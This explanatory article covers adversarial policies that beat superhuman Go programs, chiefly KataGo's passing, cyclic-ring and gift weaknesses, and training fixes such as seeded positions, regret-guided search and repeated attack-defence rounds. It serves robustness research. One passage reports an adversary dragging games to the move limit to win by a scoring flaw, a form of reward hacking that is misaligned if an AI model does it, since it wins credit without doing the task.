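The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search, which plays roughly like a weak professional. It won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, again without search. Its training took about 92,000 games and 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board and places a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules removes dead stones only where the surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed for the rest of the game, so the adversary's stones stay on the board. An empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player, so KataGo gets no points for most of what looks like its territory.

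In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points. One more pass by the adversary would make it lose by an average of 86 points.

By contrast, the adversary's value network predicted the adversary's chance of winning almost exactly. A network much smaller than KataGo's can therefore learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because the games were so different from those it had played against itself.

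Without search, KataGo was also vulnerable to much cruder play. A program that placed stones at random near the edge won 45% of its games as White. A network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to an opponent that chose its moves at random.

A little search defeats the passing attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although a version that also simulated KataGo's search won 88% of its games. Neither version worked when KataGo used 32 or more visits.

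Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when every other legal move was inside territory it couldn't lose. The passing adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the patched program. The patch barely affected normal play, since the patched program won about 46% of its games against the original.

However, the patch created a new weakness. In a seki, a standoff where the player who moves first can lose stones, passing is often correct, but the patched program isn't allowed to pass. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched program but lost to the original. A win against a patched program can therefore be a side effect of the patch, so Wang and colleagues tested their next attack on both versions.

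### The ring of stones

The next adversary, trained against the patched KataGo, found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a closed ring of stones, called a cyclic group, and then captures the whole ring.

| KataGo's setting | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original, no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
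| Original, 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| Original, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits per move. With ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The trained opponent's win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be between about 58% and 84%.

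The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo had played, but used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The later games took a lot of compute because the victim searched so much. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

### One game, move by move

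Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, describes a typical game in *Game analysis*, published by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked. KataGo played Black and used 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that by move 9 KataGo put its chance of winning above 90%. A strong human player in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage.

From move 20, the adversary built a small square group that was dead by normal standards in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. KataGo gradually surrounded the small group with a ring of stones.

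From move 74, the adversary, playing White, slowly surrounded the ring from outside, while its own supposedly dead stones remained inside. The ring needed liberties like any other chain, and White was now threatening them from both sides.

The encirclement took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have saved the ring at any point before move 189. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found one of the saving moves, but KataGo played elsewhere. The game lasted another 109 moves after the capture became unavoidable, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

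In most of the games it loses this way, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Its search detects the danger only when the capture is close enough to fall within the moves it reads ahead.

### How the trap got deeper

Wang and colleagues looked at games from throughout the adversary's training. Early on, it beat weak networks in various ways, with no strategy that a person could recognise. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building one large group with few liberties. This worked well when KataGo played without search, but almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits. After about 270 million steps, the adversary usually targeted ring-shaped groups, but it didn't win consistently against strong search until around 500 million steps.

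In a sample of games the adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In games that a later version of the adversary won against 10 million visits, the average gap was 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to search further ahead to see the consequences of its decisive mistake.

More search still helps in individual positions. Pelrine selected ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits in five other positions, which came from games it had lost while using a million visits.

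### Why beginners beat the adversary

Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by more than 250, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. The cyclic adversary played more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The adversary gives up a large part of the board to set its trap, so it is far behind if the trap fails. Beginners often make defensive moves because they can't tell whether a group is safe, and one such move may be enough to save the group.

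Similarly, as the adversary improved against later KataGo networks during training, it began to lose more often to an early one. Wang and colleagues think this was because the early network played many cautious moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. They don't think it was any better at detecting the threat.

The adversary's search modeled its opponents as KataGo, even when they were people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much, because the adversary's tricks often fail even against other versions of KataGo.

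### Copying the attack by hand

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to play the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He builds a small group and lets the program surround it. Then he surrounds the program's ring, often loosely, and makes the capture certain before the program reacts. He also has to take enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest program available on KGS at the time. He captured the ring in the other game too, but the program was far enough ahead to win anyway. He even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the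 strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

Without further training, the adversary itself won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, which these programs often didn't play. The win rates are low, but *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) points out that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games against such programs.

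Much of what the adversary learned applied only to KataGo, but programs from separate projects shared the weakness. A person who understands the attack can adapt it to another program's replies. Because the weakness is shared, it can't come from one unlucky training run or a bug in KataGo's code. But the programs had much in common, including self-play, tree search and similar networks, so the transfer results don't show which common feature is responsible.

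Gleave and colleagues also cite a DeepMind team's attack on a different program. They consider the two results strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is inherently vulnerable. However, both teams attacked Go programs, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be unusually vulnerable.

### Approximate best responses

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attack, developed at DeepMind at about the same time, mainly to measure how exploitable a program is. The opponent is fixed, and the search draws the opponent's replies from the opponent's own policy network. In games with hidden information, such as poker, the search also samples the opponent's cards, in proportion to how likely each hand is given the opponent's play so far. Timbers and colleagues call the result an approximate best response.

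The first tests of the method used several small card and board games, where the exact best response could be calculated. The method gained at least 95% of the maximum against an opponent that played at random.

In one Go experiment, two AlphaZero-style programs each faced a trained adversary. One program was standard, and the other's value network had been trained differently. Both programs used 800 visits. The standard program won only 23% of its games against the other program, but it was more robust to attack, losing about 20% of its games to its adversary, compared with 40% for the other program.

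Timbers and colleagues then trained the adversary in stages, raising the victim's search from 1 visit to 800, and reported a win rate of about 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published graph as showing a 90% win rate against a victim without search and 65% at 800 visits. Either way, the first estimate of 20–40% was much too low.

### Why success gives only a lower bound

Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, and an adversary can't do better than that:

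$$\text{exploitability}(\tau) \geq u(\text{adversary}, \tau) - v^*$$

If both sides play Black equally often, perfect play gives an average result of *v*\* = 0. With a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, an adversary's win rate of *w* means that exploitability is at least 2*w* − 1. The cyclic adversary won 95.7% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, so that version's exploitability is at least 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, apart from sampling error in the win rate. The true figure may be higher, because a better adversary could win more often.

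A failed attack is much less informative than a successful one. If the attacker wins 20% of its games, the lower bound on exploitability is −0.6, which is useless because exploitability can't be negative. A failed attack can also be misleading. The patched KataGo won every game against the passing adversary but, without search, lost every game to the cyclic one.

For the same reason, the results of 20% and 40% don't prove that one of Timbers and colleagues' programs was less exploitable than the other. The weaknesses of the program that seemed less exploitable may just have been harder for that adversary to find.

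How hard an attack is to learn is also useful to know. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a player that always folds with one that roughly approximates equilibrium play. The two players had almost equal exact exploitabilities, 1 and 1.01, but exploiting the second was harder for the adversary to learn.

### Was the passing attack a technicality?

Some Go players dismissed the passing attack because KataGo would have won under human rules, with the adversary's scattered stones counted as dead.

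KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and was set to use. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and these rules were at least as common in its training as any other set. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the option that makes KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. One commenter in the online discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* points out that the training rules were closer to human rules than the original Tromp-Taylor rules are, because KataGo didn't have to capture all dead stones in its territory. But this exception covers only stones with no possible way to survive, and the adversary's stones didn't qualify.

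The objection is still a good reason not to overstate the result. The error did KataGo no harm in games against people, which may be why it went unnoticed for years, and a small amount of search corrected it. The cyclic attack doesn't depend on the scoring rule, because the adversary captures the ring and takes it off the board.

### What does beating a fixed program prove?

Another objection is that the adversary had an unfair advantage, because it could practise for a million games against an opponent that never learned from its losses. A human champion would soon stop falling for the same trick. Such a win is also weak evidence of how well KataGo plays against ordinary opponents, who rarely create such rings.

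The adversary beat KataGo but lost to novices, which shows that it was winning by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Wang and colleagues don't claim that KataGo is weak overall.

Unlimited practice also matters less once someone has found the weakness. Pelrine could use the strategy on KGS without access to the program's network or a million practice games. Programs that people download or play online usually don't learn between games, so the same strategy can keep working.

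A program that does better in ordinary matches can do worse against a trained adversary. Of Timbers and colleagues' two Go programs, the one that did better in direct matches lost twice as many games to its adversary.

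## Can new starting positions correct a blind spot?

Losing to an adversary reveals a program's weakness but does not correct it. To correct it, developers can start some training games from positions that the program would not reach in ordinary play. The program then plays both sides and trains on the games as usual, so nobody has to label the right moves or which side is winning.

Starting some games from the blind-spot position raises *p*, the share of games in which the position comes up, in the earlier formula for the number of useful examples, *G* × *p* × *q*. Suppose the position normally arises in one game out of 100 million, and developers start one game in 1,000 from it. A run of 10 million games will then include it about 10,000 times, when it would otherwise probably not include it at all. The search still has to find the right move, but these games give the value network examples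 of what happens next, and better evaluations can help later searches find that move. However, each of these games replaces an ordinary one, and the same network has to learn from both.

### One Go problem, one week of training

KataGo's developers tried this in 2019 on problem 120 of Igo Hatsuyoron, which earlier programs had failed to solve because of its strange shapes. Huge groups race to capture each other, one liberty can decide the outcome, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. The task is to find the best score each side can get, which people had studied for years without settling.

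According to Jane Street, the training took a week on 28 graphics processors and began with the strongest network from KataGo's 2019 run. About 70% of games started from positions in the problem. The other 30% were ordinary games, to keep the network good at normal Go. The developers had first split the games evenly, but games from the problem started on a partly full board, so they were shorter and contributed fewer positions.

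A sixth of the problem games started from the problem's first position. The rest began further along, in lines from human solutions or lines the program had preferred early in the week. Human analysis therefore influenced which positions the program trained on, although it provided no training targets. The developers made each move number about equally likely, because the number of variations grows with every move and choosing evenly among all the positions would have produced mostly finished boards.

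They also adjusted White's compensation so that the program rated each starting position as even, apart from a random point or so. A one-point mistake could then decide the game, so training rewarded the program for learning exact scores.

During the week, the program repeatedly found and dropped known human variations. It rediscovered one of the strangest, a move called the guzumi, only in the last few days. It also preferred three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by three points, but the new network estimated that White would win by two, or at least by one.

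The network still misjudged some lines badly and needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move in others. The developers called the run informal. They didn't know whether a second run would find the same moves, or whether a program that always started from the problem's first position would explore enough to find them.

### The errors that analysts found later

Amateur analysts kept working on the problem with the program's help. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021), the 2019 network played the guzumi too late and failed to avoid a triple ko. A ko is a shape in which the players could capture and recapture single stones forever, so the rules forbid recapturing at once. With three kos on the board, the players can still repeat the cycle forever by moving from one ko to the next, and under Japanese rules the game then ends without a result.

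A user called Friday9i trained the network further. The December 2020 version played the guzumi early, as the analysts thought it should, but still fell into the triple ko if Black delayed the guzumi, so later training emphasized the position.

In 2021 one of the analysts reversed the order of moves in a sequence that the network had trained on. About half of the self-play games from the resulting position contained mistakes, and more visits didn't reliably reduce them. After training on these games, the next network played far better in such positions, though still not perfectly. Good play in the lines it had trained on evidently didn't guarantee that the network would play well in closely related ones, and the analysts had to find the weakness themselves before training could correct it.

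KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a larger network for the problem, dated February 2022, which Friday9i had trained for close to a year. That is a lot of work for one starting position, even a very complicated one. Jane Street's earlier post had raised the question of whether there is a way to teach a program constructed problems that takes less work than training it on each one.

### Hints and the flying dagger

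In 2020 KataGo's developers added outside positions to its training for ordinary Go. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks trained with 5% to 10% of their data from human games and other external sources. These supplied either starting positions or "hint" positions. A hint marks a move that might be unexpectedly good, and the search has to add noise to that move and examine it more deeply.

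Hints raise *q*, the chance that the search finds the right move when the position comes up. The hinted move doesn't become a training target automatically, and a correct hint can still fail if the value network misjudges the positions that follow.

The networks also trained on Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a corner opening that follows an invasion at the 3-3 point. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, lightvector calls it arguably more complex than the taisha and the avalanche, two notoriously complicated older openings. Some of its lines are blind spots even for strong programs. KataGo's developers hoped the new networks understood the opening much better, but expected them to still make mistakes in it.

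The new networks were not clearly stronger overall. In games between KataGo networks, some may have been slightly weaker than their predecessors, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely come up in such games. A rating based on self-play can therefore fall when a correction succeeds, because the network plays slightly worse in common positions and its opponents seldom reach the positions where it has improved.

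### Learning 9×9 and forgetting 19×19

KataGo's 9×9 network of 2023 took the method further. It started from networks of the main run and trained for several months on games that three powerful graphics cards generated. According to KataGo, the starting positions came from:

- an earlier, failed attempt at a 9×9 opening book, which had covered many openings but evaluated them poorly
- blind spots that people had identified
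- games between top programs on a public server, and games between human professionals and amateurs
- decisive games between versions of KataGo, leaving out the draws
- games in which one version of KataGo had far more computing than the other
- openings and handicap patterns that the developers had specified

The failed opening book was still useful as a source of starting positions, because a position doesn't need a correct evaluation to serve as one. The decisive games counteracted a separate problem, which is that strong programs draw most of their 9×9 games and the network learns little from a draw about which moves lose.

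The 200-point advantage was the best result in fast tests with a few hundred visits per move. With more visits, both sides come closer to perfect play, more games end in draws, and the advantage shrinks. Results also depend on the openings, since one program may happen to play a particular opening perfectly while another doesn't. But KataGo's site still lists the network as probably one of its strongest for 9×9, even compared with newer ones, and the developers used it for the 9×9 opening book.

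The network got worse on the full-sized 19×19 board. Its evaluations lost accuracy and drifted away from even, and it seems to have forgotten some important corner sequences. The developers expected it had also become worse at large fights. Its training had included very few games on other board sizes, all between 7×7 and 11×11, whereas the Igo Hatsuyoron run had kept 30% ordinary games.

A user can avoid this problem by loading a different network for each board size. But the developers also warn that the 9×9 network probably has new blind spots on 9×9, in variations that it plays worse than the main networks do. A test limited to the seeded positions would miss these.

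### Penrose's chess positions

In 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose published a chess position in which White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, yet the game is a draw. The queen and rooks are stuck behind locked pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White only has to keep the king on light squares. People can see this quickly, but powerful chess programs rated Black as clearly ahead.

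In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 positions of this kind, including variations of two Penrose positions. A program counted as solving a position if its estimate after searching was close enough to the true result. They also assembled a "Challenge set" of 15 puzzles, in which the program had to find every move of the solution.

They then trained AlphaZero again, with half of its games starting from the puzzles and half from the normal starting position. The program didn't get the solutions. Three further runs added more help, one step at a time:

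| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Half of games from the puzzles | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Also from later positions in the solutions | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| Also with more random choices in the first 15 moves | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Also with different counts towards the 50-move rule | 94.1% | 100% |

The later positions give away part of the answer, since a program that starts there doesn't have to find the moves leading up to them. The last change concerns the rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. In a locked position, a program may have to shuffle pieces for a very long time to reach that limit, so starting some games closer to it makes the draw easier to learn.

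In the original Penrose position, the ordinary program's network predicted a win for White, and after a search the program predicted a loss. The retrained program correctly rated the king moves to light squares as draws and the other moves as losses, with or without search.

The program had trained on the same positions it was tested on, so it could have memorised them. Zahavy and colleagues therefore split the Penrose set at random into 36 positions for training and 17 for testing. The program solved 15 of the 17. But the set contains many versions of the same position, with a piece added or removed, so most test positions were very similar to positions in the training set.

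In a harder test, the researchers held out the original Penrose position and all its variations, again 17 positions, and trained the program on the other 36. This time it solved only two. It had learned to recognise variations of particular fortresses (positions in which the weaker side can keep the stronger one out), but not a general idea it could apply to new ones. In Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius says this is normal for reinforcement learning, which tends to solve the problem it trained on without generalising.

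The improvement from 3.6% to 96.2% also starts from a lower score than a fully trained AlphaZero gets, because these experiments used a faster, weaker form of training. With the full training and the same million visits per position, AlphaZero solved about 41% of the Penrose set without training on any of it. Longer ordinary training probably accounts for part of the difference between 3.6% and 41%, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable because the study scored positions with two different tolerances.

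### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues also tried to get more variety without using the puzzles in training. They trained up to ten chess players in a single network, with an extra input that tells the network which player's move to produce. The first player trained only to win. The others also got a reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar player in the team:

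$$r = \left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{\ell}\right)^3\right)\,\phi \cdot (\psi_i - \psi_j)$$

Here φ records where the pieces stand after a move, ψᵢ is the average of φ over player *i*'s games, *j* is the player most similar to *i*, and *d* is the distance between their averages. When *d* is less than a chosen distance ℓ, player *i* earns a reward for putting pieces where player *j* seldom has them. When *d* is greater than ℓ, the reward changes sign and makes the two styles more similar again, so that the players don't play worse just to be different.

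Each player searches the position separately, and a rule then picks one player, for example the one with the highest estimated value. The following table gives results for fully trained programs with a million visits. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any player in the team solved it. "Hard Talkchess" is a collection of 200 puzzles from computer-chess enthusiasts, and the Lichess puzzles come from an online chess site.

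| Puzzle set | Ordinary AlphaZero | First player | Player chosen by rule | Any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 40.9% | 40.9% | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Hard Talkchess | 32.4% | 49.6% | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Lichess | 85.5% | 87.3% | 94.3% | 96.1% |

The team of ten players helped most on Hard Talkchess, although AlphaZero's result there has a margin of error of almost ten points. It hardly helped on the Penrose set. Different styles of play don't add much if all ten players misjudge a fortress. Starting games from the fortress gave even the weaker program direct experience of it.

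In matches against ordinary AlphaZero, the team's first player scored 54.3%, a lead of about 30 Elo points. Picking a player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points. The choice was based on each player's results against AlphaZero in other games with the same opening, so the extra 20 points depended on having played this opponent before. The team used no more training games than AlphaZero because its players shared them. But on puzzles each player has to run its own search, so a team of ten needs ten times as much computing per position.

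### Restarting from stored positions

People chose the starting positions in all the seeding experiments so far. Go-Exploit, the method in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, collects them automatically. The program keeps an archive of positions that came up in its games or that its search examined, so the archive can include positions reached by moves it considered but never played. Some training games start from the normal position and the others from a random position in the archive.

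Restarts also make games shorter. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary AlphaZero finished about 75 games per training step, while Go-Exploit finished more than 147 with the same number of training positions. This gave Go-Exploit's value network about twice as many independent results to learn from. Its average squared error in test games was between 0.21 and 0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero, even though those games all began from the normal starting position.

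A third of the way through training, Go-Exploit won 75–80% of its 9×9 Go games against AlphaZero. By the end, this had fallen to 64–67%, and the two programs did about equally well against a fixed opponent. Go-Exploit also learned faster in Connect Four, but AlphaZero could reach the same final level with different settings and longer training. So the evidence is stronger for faster learning than for a higher limit on playing strength.

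KataGo varies its games by playing the first few moves according to the raw policy network and by sometimes going back to an earlier position to try another move. When the Go-Exploit study added these methods to AlphaZero for Connect Four, they helped slightly, but less than the archive did.

### Choosing the positions with the largest errors

A random position from the archive is often one that the program already plays well. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* gives each position a score called regret, which measures how wrong the program's estimates were from that point to the end of the game:

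$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}(V_i - z)^2$$

*T* is the last move, *z* is the result and *V*ᵢ is the search's estimate for the move it chose at step *i*. If a program loses after estimating 0.9 at every step, the regret is about 3.6, compared with about 0.01 if it had estimated −0.9 throughout.

An extra part of the network learns to rank positions by regret, including positions that were searched but never played. The program stores the positions with the highest regret, 100 in the main experiments, and starts half of its games from them. A position with twice the regret of another is about 1,000 times as likely to be chosen. After each restart, the program updates the position's score, and other positions gradually replace those it has mastered.

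In 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, this method ended an average of 77 Elo points above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit's early lead over AlphaZero faded, probably because random sampling finds fewer useful positions as the program improves.

The well-trained 9×9 network's win rate against KataGo rose nine percentage points with about 100 hours of graphics-card time on top of the original 1,060. The same number of extra training rounds with Go-Exploit brought no improvement. Calculating regret made each round about 3% slower for this network, and 25% slower for a much smaller one.

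The average regret of the stored positions fell substantially during training. In Go it fell from 0.655 when a position entered the store to 0.296 when it left. Part of this fall would happen without any learning, because a position enters after an unusually bad result and the next result is likely to be less extreme. The gains in matches are better evidence that the network learned something.

Regret also stays low when both sides overlook the same winning move, because the result agrees with the program's estimate. The position therefore never enters the store.

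### Playing towards one's own mistakes

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the program chooses moves so that its errors come up more often in training games. Within the search tree, the program searches as usual on its own turns. On the opponent's turns, it searches normally for only a small number of visits, such as five, and then chooses the opponent's replies at random, in proportion to the visits each reply had received by then.

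Suppose four of the first five visits go to a weak reply and one goes to the reply that refutes the program's move. An ordinary search would shift towards the refutation as further visits showed its strength. Search-contempt keeps sending only a fifth of its visits there. If the move is worth 0.5 after the weak reply and −1 after the refutation, its average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the program may well play it. The adversary that beat KataGo chose its traps in a similar way, but here the opponent is the program itself.

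Joshi describes a roughly equal chess position in which ordinary search chose a sound rook move, while search-contempt chose a pawn push. The network rated the position after the pawn push as level, at 0.004, but White was losing, and a deeper evaluation gave −0.82. One move later, the network's estimate had dropped to −0.34. An ordinary training game would have avoided this line, so the network would have had no chance to correct its evaluation.

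Self-play needs some mistakes, because otherwise strong chess programs draw nearly every game. The usual way to get them is to choose moves more randomly. Joshi adjusted this method and search-contempt to produce the same proportion of draws, then played them against each other. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, a lead of 70 Elo points, with a 95% range of roughly 20 to 120. It can therefore make games just as varied with less damage to the quality of play.

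Search-contempt also works well in odds chess, where the stronger side starts without a piece. Playing without its queen against a fixed opponent, an ordinary search won 35% of its games at 800 visits per move but only 25% at 20,000, because it assumed increasingly perfect replies and stopped setting traps. Search-contempt won 58% at 800 visits and 82% at 20,000. Programs using it gained about 150 points against people online.

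Joshi suggests that a program could learn chess from nothing this way with a few hundred thousand games, for tens of thousands of dollars instead of millions, and that it might be harder to attack. No training run has tested these proposals yet. One possible difficulty is that the search gives most of its visits to moves like the losing pawn push, which would then become the policy network's target. Training would have to correct the value network before the policy network learned to favor such moves. The program also can't reuse its search from one turn to the next, because each side searches a different kind of tree.

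### Giving surprising positions more weight

When a search does find an unexpected move, the program can make more use of it without playing any extra games. KataGo measures the surprise in a position by how far the search's move probabilities π differ from the priors *p*:

$$D = \sum_a \pi_a \log\frac{\pi_a}{p_a}$$

In a game with *n* fully searched positions, position *i* then gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{D_i}{\sum_j D_j}$$

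The average weight is 1. If a game has 100 such positions and one of them accounts for a tenth of the total surprise, its weight is 5.5. The program writes that position into the training data five times, and half of the time it adds a sixth copy. A position with no surprise has a weight of 0.5, so the program leaves it out half of the time.

This makes the policy network assign somewhat too much probability to rare good moves. KataGo's developers consider this fairly harmless, because the policy network only suggests moves for the search to check. They call the method one of the larger improvements between the 2020 run and earlier ones. They had already used a version of it in the Igo Hatsuyoron run, so that experiment didn't test new starting positions alone.

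Weighting by surprise works only if the search finds the move. KataGo tries to make that more likely by directing more of its noise at promising moves. In three blind spots that the developers examined, an older network had given the correct moves priors of only 0.008%, 0.03% and 0.11%, but nearly all the other moves on the board had even lower priors. KataGo therefore spreads half of the noise evenly and concentrates the rest on moves whose priors are higher than most. The developers have not confirmed the benefit in a controlled run.

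Capturing a ring of stones would produce high regret and a large surprise, but only if one side tried it. When both sides evaluate the ring as safe, it usually survives, and the result reinforces the wrong evaluation. People had to supply the positions for this weakness. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's main run began to include hand-written examples of cyclic attacks in December 2022.

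## Do corrected programs withstand new attacks?

After KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, the adversary that had exposed the weakness stopped winning, but new adversaries soon beat the corrected networks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this correction and two others: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. They trained new adversaries against each finished program, using the method that had worked against the original KataGo.

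### Seeded ring positions

KataGo's main training run at first started 0.08% of its games from hand-written ring positions. Online players kept finding other kinds of ring, and as KataGo's developer, David Wu, added them, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), he wrote that the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically within two months and were still improving, though some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn.

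Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long.

One of their new adversaries found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. They started it from an early version of the original adversary that didn't yet specialise in rings, to encourage it to find something else. The new adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although they estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

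In the gift attack, KataGo adds a stone to a single stone of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but that would restore the position from before it added the stone, and the superko rule forbids repeating an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary's capture revives one of its dead groups.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post about the study, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The rule almost never matters, and the same shape is harmless in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order. The developer's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those games. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring.

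The gift adversary also exploited a flaw in its own training. It dragged out games with long ko fights until 59% of them reached the move limit, where the software scored the board as it stood. The adversary could therefore get credit for a win in a position it would have lost by playing on. Counting these games as losses cut the share reaching the limit to 22%, and penalizing them more heavily than ordinary losses reduced it to zero.

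In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a new ring adversary to KataGo's training. The ring adversary had won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits. By May the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits, and the ring adversary's win rate had fallen to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues responded by taking the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and training it further against the May 2024 network. It learned to make a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics card), or 0.7% of the computing used to train the May 2024 network. The figure is 9% if the adversary's earlier training is included. The win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

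Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the original attack, learned the new ones too. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits with the larger ring, after two failed attempts. The ring attack that Wu had countered was harder to copy and took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He succeeded by making the decisive threat look like an ordinary attempt to capture other stones. His gift attack worked only against the network without search and failed at 256 and 512 visits.

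### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the rings that someone has thought of. For their next defence, Tseng and colleagues let an adversary find the positions. They started with the KataGo network from June 2022, which had never trained on rings, and the adversary that beat it. In each round they trained the defender until its results against the latest adversary levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved defender.

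The defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so the games against the adversary supplied about a tenth of its training positions. In preliminary tests, a larger share of adversary data often weakened its ordinary play, and a much smaller share slowed its progress against the attack. After nine rounds, it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original network at 4,096 visits, though still clearly superhuman.

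In every round the defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the current adversary at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played badly by normal standards.

The final defender still beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training window was large enough to hold the games from every round. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted that the program would learn to guard against rings in one corner, the adversary would move to the next, and the program would forget the first defense while learning the second.

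The defender still lost to new variations of the attack. The adversaries changed the size of the ring, its location and the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the same defence works against all of them. The last adversary, which the defender never trained against, uses a small diamond-shaped group inside the ring. It won 59% of its games against the defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had trained only against defenders with up to 512 visits. Its whole training history took 26% as much computing as the defender's.

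Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had no access to the earlier defenders. One took 5% as much compute to train as the defender and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. It gets the defender to build a ring containing bamboo joints, a normally reliable shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. If the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner connects at the other. When the adversary plays there, the defender makes the usual connection, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. The defender could have saved the ring by capturing one of the adversary's many stones that had a single liberty.

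The other adversary passes several times at the start of the game and then also goes for a ring. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

At 4,096 visits these two adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games, and they improved little with further training. They had probably got stuck on a weaker strategy, since the last adversary of the series did beat the defender even when it searched deeply.

### Does the network count liberties twice?

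Wu's explanation for the ring error starts from the fact that a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. The network could count a chain's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone in one direction, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

A simplified version shows where this goes wrong. Number the stones along the chain, and let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties at stone *i*, counting each liberty at one stone only. After *t* layers, stone *i* has the total

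$$T_i(t) = \ell_i + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(\ell_{i-k} + \ell_{i+k}\right)$$

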